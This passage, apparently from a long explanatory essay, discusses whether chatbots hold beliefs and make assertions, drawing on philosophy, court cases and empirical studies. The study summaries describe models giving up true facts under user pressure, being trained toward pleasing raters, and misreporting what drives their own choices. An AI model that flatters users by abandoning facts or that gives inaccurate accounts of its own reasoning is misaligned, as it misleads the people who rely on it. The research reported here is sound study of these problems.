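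Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights still explain the model's replies, because the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same vectors from them. Companies rely on this when they move a conversation to another server. Beckmann and Butlin's best evidence against him comes from a small experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model's replies had come to present it as a conscious being, and altered the vectors stored for those replies without changing the transcript. When each version was asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model's replies all described it as a "ghost in the machine", and the altered model's replies all described it as a "language model". The stored vectors therefore affect the model's next reply, although in normal use the transcript and the weights determine those vectors.

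Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread for the same reasons. If a second model takes over a conversation, it has to process the transcript from the start and may form different states, such as a plan for a different rhyme. They think such a conversation involves two minds, one after the other.

Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, because a character such as the helpful assistant may have more coherent beliefs and values than a conversation in which the character changes. But people can survive drastic changes of personality. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet he is usually thought to have remained the same person. Beckmann and Butlin leave open the choice between the virtual instance and the two kinds of persona.

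The choice of believer makes little difference for the answer about Burundi, because almost any conversation with the model will produce that answer. It matters more for what users tell a chatbot. If a user mentions that her sister has moved to Burundi, a believer confined to that conversation, such as a virtual instance or a thread, could believe it only there. A model-persona that believed it would also be present in conversations where nobody has mentioned the sister. If two users gave the model-persona conflicting reports of an election in Burundi, it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this absurd, and they compare it to a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences.

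## Whether a chatbot's answer is an assertion

Even if a chatbot believes nothing, its answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda might be an assertion, since people can assert things they don't believe. A spokeswoman, for example, may read out sales figures that she doubts. Her listeners can still rely on the figures, repeat them and complain if they turn out to be false.

But the spokeswoman has beliefs, and a chatbot may have none. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 that a machine makes assertions only in "an impoverished sense", because asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. If Bernard Williams was right, a speaker can assert a claim without believing it, but must be capable of belief. Other accounts of assertion require less of the speaker's mind.

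### Three accounts of assertion

Paul Grice explained communication in terms of what speakers intend. When Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he intends her to believe it, to notice that he intends this, and to believe it partly because she has noticed. The last condition separates telling from other ways of passing on information. If Bob left an atlas open where Alice would see it, she might learn the same fact, but he wouldn't have told her.

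On Grice's account, a chatbot asserts something only if it has intentions about what its user believes, which Shanahan's BOT lacked. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, sees no good reason in chatbots' design to credit them with intentions, beliefs or knowledge, although theories of conversation rely heavily on all three. Williams and Bayne add that studies up to 2024 found models' reasoning about other people's mental states brittle at best. But they also cite evidence that adults often rely on cruder shortcuts when they talk to each other, so Grice's account may be too demanding even for people. A defendant who says "I didn't do it" to a jury she knows will convict her is surely asserting it, though she can hardly intend them to believe her.

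Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that you should assert something only if you know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists this rule among the most prominent proposals about what knowledge requires of us. Ordinary speech offers some support for it, since people challenge claims by asking "How do you know?", and "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds absurd. Rival versions require only that the claim be true, or that the speaker believe it or have good grounds for it.

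Someone who breaks the rule that one should assert only what one knows has still made an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. A chatbot that knew nothing could therefore still make assertions, though all of them would be improper. Whether it does so depends on whether the rule applies to it at all. The fact that a false answer is a fault doesn't show that the rule applies, because a false reading from a thermometer is also a fault, and thermometers aren't subject to rules of speech.

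The philosopher Emma Borg has claimed that the norm for a model's output is plausibility, not truth. If so, a chatbot that convincingly named Tanzania would not have broken the norm. That seems about right for a bare model, but less convincing for a chatbot whose developers have trained it to be accurate and whose users complain when it isn't. Williams and Bayne observe that people who worry about chatbots making things up already assume that some outputs present things as facts. The same people don't mind invented events in a short story the user asked for.

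Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. A woman who asserts that Burundi is south of Rwanda must back it up if challenged, and she entitles others to repeat it on her authority. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, calls the link with commitment influential, though philosophers disagree about what the commitment involves. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, uses Brandom's ideas to argue that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, its statements may be false or unstable, so asking about commitment and accountability is more useful than asking about reference.

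Chatbots do best on this account, at least on the surface. Williams and Bayne say we expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, not contradict herself a moment later and withdraw the claim if it proves unsupported. A talking clock does none of this, but they think advanced chatbots do all of it impressively often, though far from perfectly.

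However, acting like someone with a commitment may not be the same as having one. If Bob tells Alice one thing on Monday and denies it on Friday, she can remind him of what he said, and he will have to explain himself. A chatbot without stored memory has no record on Friday of Monday's conversation. The user could paste in the old answer and get an apology, but the chatbot would lose nothing by apologizing.

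### Whether anything is at stake for a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two conditions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it in some way for breaking the norms of assertion.

Butlin and Viebahn think that a model that has only been pretrained does not meet the first condition, because its outputs have no function beyond being probable. Post-training for correctness, or for sticking to reliable sources, may give a chatbot's outputs the function of being true. But they think such a chatbot still does not meet the second condition, which they divide into three parts. To show that the third part is needed, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates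 itself.

| What being open to sanctions requires | Person | Thermometer with a complaint button | Chatbot trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep track of how credible it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It responds to their doing so | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through human ratings in post-training |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | Yes | No | Probably not |

The thermometer responds to complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that people punish it or that it asserts anything. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that to assert something, a speaker needs interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

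On this view, a chatbot could believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda, say so and defend the claim with a map, but still not assert it, because the chatbot had nothing at stake. That is hard to accept if assertion is mainly a way of sharing information. It is more plausible if assertion exists because speakers have something to lose, which is why we can usually believe strangers who give us directions.

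Williams and Bayne think small children are a problem for any strict condition on assertion. A toddler who is asked what she did today answers "zoo!" She may not fully understand the word, she has only a limited grasp of other people's minds, and she faces no serious consequences if people stop believing her. Yet her answer looks like an early form of her older brother's statement that he went to the zoo. They call it proto-assertion and compare it with a child's first steps, which are not quite walking.

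They place chatbots in the same category as toddlers, although with different strengths. A chatbot's behaviour fits the norms of assertion much better than a toddler's does, and its grasp of many concepts may be firmer. But nobody doubts that the toddler has been to the zoo, or that she will grow up to be a full speaker. "Proto-assertion" suggests an early stage of something, and chatbots may not be at an early stage of anything. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. They think someone has either promised or not, and that asserting works the same way.

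In a talk on machine communication, Marsili proposed a different compromise, that "assertion" covers several conceptions and artificial utterances satisfy some of them better than others. This would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about whether chatbots make assertions. *Making AI Intelligible*, an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever, suggests that philosophers could remove the features specific to human speech from existing theories to get a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to produce the new theory and show that it is better than the old ones, which Cappelen and Dever have not done.

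In a lecture, the linguist David Schlangen explained why assuming that only persons can assert things doesn't settle whether language models do. Someone who is sure that the models aren't persons will conclude that they don't assert, while someone who is sure that they do assert will conclude that they are persons. Schlangen (2025) draws the first conclusion and holds that chatbots produce only "loose talk".

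### Speaking for a company

Perhaps somebody other than the chatbot makes the assertion. Philip Nickel imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop to ask for flour. She says the words, but Nickel treats the request as the father's and holds him responsible for it. On this model, a chatbot's answer would be a proxy assertion, made on behalf of the people who built or deployed it.

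Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department endorses in advance whatever the system produces, so it is natural to say that the department has fined the driver. An airline's customer-service chatbot is similar, because the airline has chosen to answer customers this way and customers think they are dealing with the airline.

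The answer about Burundi is different because nobody at the company that built the chatbot has considered, on the user's behalf, where Burundi is. The company has probably also warned users that answers may be wrong. If two users get conflicting answers, it would be odd to say that the company has contradicted itself. Williams and Bayne note that chatbots also differ from the recorded voice that tells passengers to mind the gap, since a person chose the exact words of that recording.

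Butlin and Viebahn raise another problem for the proxy account, which applies even in the airline's case. An actor hired to read out a company's statement is only a channel for it. A spokeswoman who takes questions has to work out what the company would want to say, and she makes her own assertions about its position. If she gets the position wrong, her employer can blame her. If we treat a chatbot as a mere channel, we class it with a talking clock. A chatbot that composes new answers is more like the spokeswoman, but to treat it as one we would have to show that it can make assertions itself, which the proxy account was supposed to make unnecessary.

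*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that naming a company as the responsible party does not close the gap in responsibility for what a chatbot says, because the commitments that come with speech are between the speaker and the person spoken to. Someone misled by a friend can ask "Why did you tell me that?" and expect the friend's own reason. A company can offer a misled user a refund, but it had no reason for telling her that particular thing.

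### The bullshit argument

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that if a chatbot is a speaker of some kind, it is one that doesn't care whether what it says is true. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter has no interest in it. Hicks and his colleagues think this describes everything a language model produces, including its true answers. They prefer "bullshit" to the usual term "hallucination" because the latter suggests that a system normally perceives the world and has now perceived it wrongly.

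"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes a strong sense of "bullshit", which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from a weak sense, which involves only indifference to truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT clearly bullshits in at least the weak sense.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores the truth because of an ulterior motive, like a student bluffing through a seminar. An actor learning lines also doesn't care whether they are true, but nobody calls that bullshit. If chatbots have no motives, calling their output bullshit is no longer a moral criticism.

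Routledge also disputes the claim that language models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well a model tracks the truth this way depends on its training data and post-training, so some models do it better than others. Butlin and Viebahn's point about function strengthens this reply, because developers who reward a model for correct answers are not indifferent to truth, even if the model is.

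The strength of this reply depends on the training. Raters sometimes prefer a false answer, as they did with the one about ketchup and smoothies, and a chatbot trained on their approval could learn to please people instead of informing them. That would be closer to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. Fisher (2024) explains in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that this would matter because a bullshitter damages the standing of truth itself by treating it as irrelevant, whereas a liar breaks the norm of truthfulness.

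Frankfurt's idea of bullshit applies literally to chatbots only if they say things, which many sceptics deny. A compass, for example, can't bullshit, because it doesn't say anything. And if every output is bullshit, including the correct answer about Burundi, calling them all bullshit doesn't help a user tell that answer from an invented one. A useful criticism would identify the particular models, topics or answers for which nothing in the training has favoured truth.

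### Whether the words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than those who deny that chatbots make assertions. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a particular occasion, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. If both premises are true, a chatbot's sentence about Burundi has no literal meaning.

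They begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see the cricket bat and naturally think she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention therefore seems to settle what she said, despite all the evidence available to her audience.

Other sentences also depend on the speaker's intention for their meaning. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" might mean that Maya was wearing her own glasses, that Sita needed hers to see that far, or that one woman had borrowed the other's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model produced those words without intending any of these readings, nothing would make any one of them correct.

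Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a general argument, since "Burundi is south of Rwanda" doesn't look ambiguous. Sounds and marks get their meaning only from conventions, which differ between communities. In British English, "There is something in the boot" can be about the back of a car, while to a Canadian it is about footwear. They argue that a speaker's intention is needed to determine which conventions apply, even for a sentence that has only one meaning in English.

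Their first premise is stronger for Sita's bat than for a sentence about Burundi. An opponent can agree that intentions resolve ambiguities and still hold, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, that the history of a word like "Burundi" is enough to give it a reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even a speaker who defers to others must intend to defer. A user who isn't sure which boot a chatbot means can also ask, and the reply will usually fit the rest of the conversation, which is evidence of intention that wind-blown marks in sand don't provide. An interpretationist would say that having the intention consists in this pattern of replies.

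The argument depends on its second premise, that models lack the necessary intentions, and that premise is open to all the disputes about whether models have mental states.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs, much as a listener could forecast the weather from the frog whose croak sounded like "rain". Mallory, who also thinks chatbots' words are literally meaningless, calls what such readers receive "quasi-testimony".

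### Testimony or a reading

A listener who accepts testimony relies on the speaker. When Bob says that he has checked the map, Alice can believe him without checking it herself, partly because he has vouched for what he said and would be to blame if he had lied. A nurse who reads a thermometer relies instead on knowing, or trusting that someone else knows, that this kind of device is accurate to within a fraction of a degree under certain conditions.

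If chatbots don't make assertions, their users are in the nurse's position and need evidence that the system is reliable on the kind of question they are asking. This evidence is harder to get for a chatbot than for a thermometer, because a thermometer measures one thing, while a chatbot may answer questions about countries very well and questions about villages poorly. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. A reader may distrust a stranger's letter because of bad spelling or a confused argument, but a chatbot's false answers are usually as well written as its true ones.

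Unlike an instrument, though, a chatbot can be asked how it arrived at an answer, and it can give an explanation and a link to the page it used. The user can then read the page, whose author may well have asserted something. The chatbot has then worked like a catalogue, directing her to someone else's testimony, and it matters little whether its own answer is an assertion. A user who doesn't follow the link is still relying on the chatbot's track record.

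Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have proposed a middle category, quasi-trust, in which people expect a technology to work as it should, not merely as it has so far. A patient who relies on a hospital's heart monitor expects it to work as it should because manufacturers, inspectors and staff have obligations to her. If it fails, she can be indignant with them, but not with the monitor. Quasi-trust seems to describe how people can reasonably rely on chatbots better than pure testimony or pure measurement does, provided that someone has similar obligations to the users.

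### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page on the airline's website showed, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest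 and fees.

OpenAI won a case in a very different setting, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and received a summary in which Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him before trial. It reasoned that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact, since OpenAI warned users about errors and the conversation itself contained signs that the output might be wrong. The journalist had not believed it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

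Later that year, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on the social network X had posted, falsely, that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because the company had adopted it by publishing it on an account it ran.

In the Canadian and German cases, the statement was legally attributed to the company, whether or not anyone at Air Canada or xAI had written, read or believed it. This fits the proxy account better than its critics might expect. The attribution depended mostly on the setting. A customer who uses an airline's website is dealing with the airline, and a post on a public account is published to the world under its owner's control. A private exchange with a general-purpose chatbot, full of warnings, has neither feature.

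None of this settles whether the chatbot itself made an assertion. Negligent misrepresentation concerns whether a company took reasonable care over information that customers would rely on, and a wrong figure in a printed timetable could raise the same issue. Defamation law is closer to the theory of assertion, since its test is whether readers would take the words as a statement of fact. But a sentence can meet this test even if its author never meant it that way. A company's victory also doesn't show that no assertion took place, because people often assert false things without owing anyone damages.

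The law could also place duties on companies without treating individual answers as anyone's statements. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) discusses what it calls careless speech, whose harms build up gradually over the long term. Compensating one misled passenger does little about such harm. A duty on developers to make their models more truthful might do more, and it would apply whether or not a chatbot can assert anything.

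## Whether models behave as if they had stable beliefs

For interpretationists, and largely for superficialists too, whether a chatbot has beliefs depends on how well its answers and actions fit together. Researchers can test this without deciding whether a chatbot asserts anything, by asking it about the same thing in several ways, giving it a chance to act on its answer, or arguing with it. The results seem to conflict. In one study, a single number predicts most of what a strong model decides about a case. In another, a model agrees that the Earth is flat after the user applies some emotional pressure.

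### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers about a case all reflect one degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a patient, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes, and judges whether he has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judges whether a certain player is one. In the third, it forecasts the results of social science experiments. In one experiment, some people read that share prices were rising, others read about mobile phone networks, and both groups then answered a question about how blue-collar workers were doing.

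Each case came with 16 differently worded questions. Three required an estimate of how likely something was, given as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between ranges. One required a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 required a decision under a stated rule or stakes and came in matched sets of three.

Suppose a model's degree of belief that the patient is ill is 0.4. In one question from a set, the instruction is to screen him if the probability is at least 1/3, so the model should screen him. In another, a bet wins two points if he is ill and loses one if he isn't. The expected gain is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should accept. In the third, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The expected loss is 0.6 from screening and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from not screening, so the model should screen him. At a degree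 of belief of 0.3, all three answers change, because the probability is below 1/3, the bet loses 0.1 points on average, and the expected loss is 0.7 from screening and 0.6 from not screening. The other sets work the same way with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The chance that the model acts, for example by screening the patient or taking the bet, depends on z:

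logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 0.5, negative below it and positive above it. Each question has its own a and b, which are the same for every case in a domain, and each case has its own z, which is the same for all 16 questions. A larger b means that the decision depends more strictly on belief. Together, a and b determine the tipping point, where the model is as likely to act as not. The table shows two invented models, both with a tipping point of 1/3.

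| Degree of belief z | Chance of acting if a = 2.77 and b = 4 | Chance of acting if a = 0.69 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The model with b = 4 almost follows the rule "act above one third". The model with b = 1 tends to follow it but often does the opposite. When a question asks for a numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the answers scatter around z, which puts z on the probability scale.

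They estimated a and b from most of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. If a model's answers were mostly unrelated, neither prediction would be accurate.

### Weak models, strong models and a single stated probability

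The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases with different outcomes, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. These models' decisions usually became more likely as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

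Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version of the formula in two domains, then tested it on the third and on a wording of the stakes that it had not been fitted to. Its predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got worse for weaker ones. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

Weaker models also treated equivalent questions differently. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the matching rule about probability. This effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose tipping points the paper plots. Its tipping points were also the closest to the thresholds in the instructions.

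For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers, so researchers hardly need 16 questions. When a strong model puts the chance of kidney disease at 40%, that figure is a good guide to what the model will do about the patient, and a considerably better guide than the same figure from a weak model.

Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning first, which helps explain the agreement. A capable model can write out an estimate, such as "about 40%", and then apply the rule in the question. Its answers may agree because it repeats much the same calculation each time, without any lasting belief about the patient. But this isn't a strong objection, since a doctor who read the same unfamiliar file 16 times, with no memory of the earlier readings, would also have to form her opinion afresh.

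### How much depends on the chain of reasoning

If a model works out its opinion each time, the opinion may depend on how the reasoning goes. Smolin and Wilder measured this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate chains of reasoning, then continued each chain five times by asking for a probability. This gave 750 answers per model and domain.

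About half the variation in the model's answers about a given case came from which chain it was continuing. For example, one chain might lead to answers around 20% for a patient and another to around 40%. A further experiment tested how well the answers that followed one chain predicted other answers about the same case. They usually predicted answers that followed the same chain better, sometimes much better, but they were still of some use in predicting answers that followed a different chain.

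This makes the question of who holds the belief partly measurable. Much of what a model will say about a patient is the same across conversations, because its weights are the same. But part of its opinion exists only in the conversation where it wrote the reasoning behind it. Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, is therefore a better candidate for holding an opinion about a new patient than the model as a whole.

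### Saying one thing and betting another

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B, with what the models did in three situations.

In one experiment, the models bet on real forecasting questions, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The prompt included the market's odds and an instruction to bet in line with the model's beliefs. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet against it if the market's odds imply 80%, because the price is too high. Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin toss. On the real questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models were often wrong more than half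 the time.

Even if the models treated the market's odds as evidence and revised their estimates, a partial revision would not explain their bets. A model that moved partway from 60% towards the market's 80% would still think the price too high, and should still bet against the event. When Pal and colleagues changed how much the model was supposed to value extra money, its choices of side in the two versions had a correlation of around 90%. So something fairly stable was guiding the bets, other than the confidence the researchers had measured.

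Another experiment used quiz questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian. Each model could either answer or call a search tool that it was told was reliable. Models tended to search more when they had been less confident, but the link was only moderate, and for some models and measures of confidence there was almost none. In the last experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend confident answers and give up doubtful ones, while the stronger Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

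Pal and colleagues measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from how often it repeated an answer, and by asking it. These measures differed in how well they matched the model's actions. Pal and colleagues suggest that none of the measures may capture the belief the model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed confidence at all. They suspect that each explanation is partly right.

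*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder also worked on, found a smaller gap. It tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide.

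If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has inferred from the evidence, its decision should not improve a prediction based on that probability. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of being ill but diagnoses only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama, but by only about 5 or 6% for the other three settings.

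They also checked whether a higher stated probability made a diagnosis more likely. It clearly did in nine combinations, and the evidence was weaker in six. In the remaining combination, Llama with children with fever, the model's choices did not move consistently with its stated probabilities.

### Probabilities that don't add up

A person's degrees of belief should also be consistent with each other. If 30% of a group are smokers, and the chance of a disease is 20% for smokers and 10% for everyone else, then the chance for someone picked at random is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. Yamin and colleagues asked their models for probabilities like these and found that the answers were usually inconsistent. The models whose actions best matched their stated probabilities did not always give the most consistent answers. A system can apparently act on its estimates even when they break the rules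 of probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected from separate conversations often break such rules, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. A model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, so it can make later ones agree with them.

Other researchers test how models update on evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer, as it did for Cappelen and Dever's bag of marbles. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models that don't reason step by step update inaccurately even in a simple artificial setting. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* compares bare models from five families and finds that larger and more capable ones follow the theorem more closely. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that models' answers to multiple-choice questions drift at first when researchers resample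 them, but eventually settle into a coherent pattern.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tried several ways of having a model take evidence into account and measured how far each departed from Bayes' theorem. Some followed the theorem almost exactly, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task. They conclude that the models start from faulty assumptions about how the world works, and exact reasoning from faulty assumptions can do worse than a good rule of thumb. Departing from Bayes' theorem is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks beliefs, since it may help the system get things right.

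### Whether models know why they choose

A model may make consistent choices without being able to identify what drives them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) gave models pairs of options with four features, each rated low, medium or high. One drug might be more effective while the other was safer. Other problems involved policies and software. Models from four families, each tested with and without extended reasoning, picked an option and named the feature that mattered most.

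Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems per theme to estimate how much weight each model gave to each feature. With these weights, they correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in 100 new problems. But the feature that a model named as most important was the most influential one in their analysis only 61.0% of the time.

Some mismatches are harmless, because two features may matter almost equally. The named feature was wrong in 11% of cases when one feature clearly dominated and in 42% when the top two were close. In 314 mismatches, the researchers also removed the information about one feature at a time. Removing the feature identified by their analysis changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The analysis was therefore a better guide than the model's own account, although neither was reliable.

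Freedman and Toni call this a weak form of "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's theory. Strictly speaking, they measured priorities, such as caring more about safety than about how long a drug lasts. A model could describe its priorities wrongly and still have firm beliefs about both drugs.

### Arguing a model out of the obvious

In these experiments on choices and probabilities, the only person who challenged the models was the user in Pal and colleagues' study, who told them once that they were wrong. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with models at length. They define core beliefs as beliefs on which much else depends, such as 2 + 2 = 4, which all counting and measurement presuppose. People generally hold on to these beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, as when a philosophy student who can't refute a sceptic still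 believes that she has hands.

Sokol and colleagues tried to get models to accept, or at least suspend judgment on, five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model merely repeats its training data, exploited whatever the model had already conceded, and criticised its way of arguing, none of which is evidence for the five claims.

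All eight models from October 2025 firmly rejected the falsehoods at first, but all eventually agreed with them, typically within three to eight turns. When the user asked a DeepSeek model to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us", it answered that the Earth was flat. GPT-4o also agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, held out longer. Some of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models, but they were more vulnerable to philosophical arguments. They would concede that their confidence only reflected their training and that they could not check it independently. The user then argued that they had no right to reject any particular claim, and they eventually gave up the fact in question. None kept the belief while admitting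 that they couldn't answer the argument. The argument was a bad reason to accept that the Earth is flat, because it casts just as much doubt on that claim.

The results show that users can get models to abandon these answers, but not how often they would succeed, because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of five conversations. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, just like endorsing the falsehood. They excluded answers that the model marked as hypothetical, but they accept that a model might have been playing along without saying so. On Shanahan's role-play account, a model that says the Earth is flat may simply have switched to a role that the user gave it. Each new conversation began with the model rejecting the falsehood again, so its tendency to say that the Earth is round outlasted the conversations in which it gave way.

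Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture of stability and change in vaguer opinions. They gave eight models 42 questions about matters such as human nature and morality, and a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On the questionnaire, the models on average rated the world lower than a sample of 5,171 people did on all four scales, and each model's scores varied little over ten attempts.

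Prompts could change these opinions. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant barely changed its scores on the first questionnaire, but telling it that it was an accountant who helped clients evade taxes made it rate the world as less good and less safe. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care shifted more than half of its positions on the second questionnaire. The researchers use "belief" only in a functional sense, close to Chalmers's quasi-belief. Their results fit the idea that a character can have its own opinions, but people's answers to such questions also vary with their mood and company.

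### Telling a user's belief from a fact

Keeping track of someone else's beliefs is a different ability from having beliefs. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Burundi is north of Rwanda. Do I believe that Burundi is north of Rwanda?" The correct answer is yes, although the belief is false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions like this in *Belief in the Machine*, and published the final version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

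That version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. All the models had trouble acknowledging a user's false beliefs. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact* reports that models were 34.3% less likely to recognise a user's false belief than a true one, and that the figure was 38.6% for models from before May 2024.

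In Suzgun and colleagues' 2024 results, models did much better with a third person's beliefs (80.7%) than with the user's own (54.4%), so they can represent someone as holding a belief. The gap may arise because post-training teaches chatbots to correct users' mistakes, so they correct the claim about Burundi instead of answering the question about the user. The figures describe models released before November 2025, not the latest ones.

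This is a practical problem for a doctor or lawyer who needs a record of what a patient or client thinks, but it is weak evidence about whether models themselves have beliefs. Small children often fail tests about other people's false beliefs, and few people conclude from this that the children have no beliefs.

### Why the studies disagree

Model strength explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Pal and colleagues tested several small or older models, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weak models behave incoherently. But in Pal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between how consistently a model acted and how well it did the task was only 0.51 on average. The correlation between consistency and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) was just 0.17.

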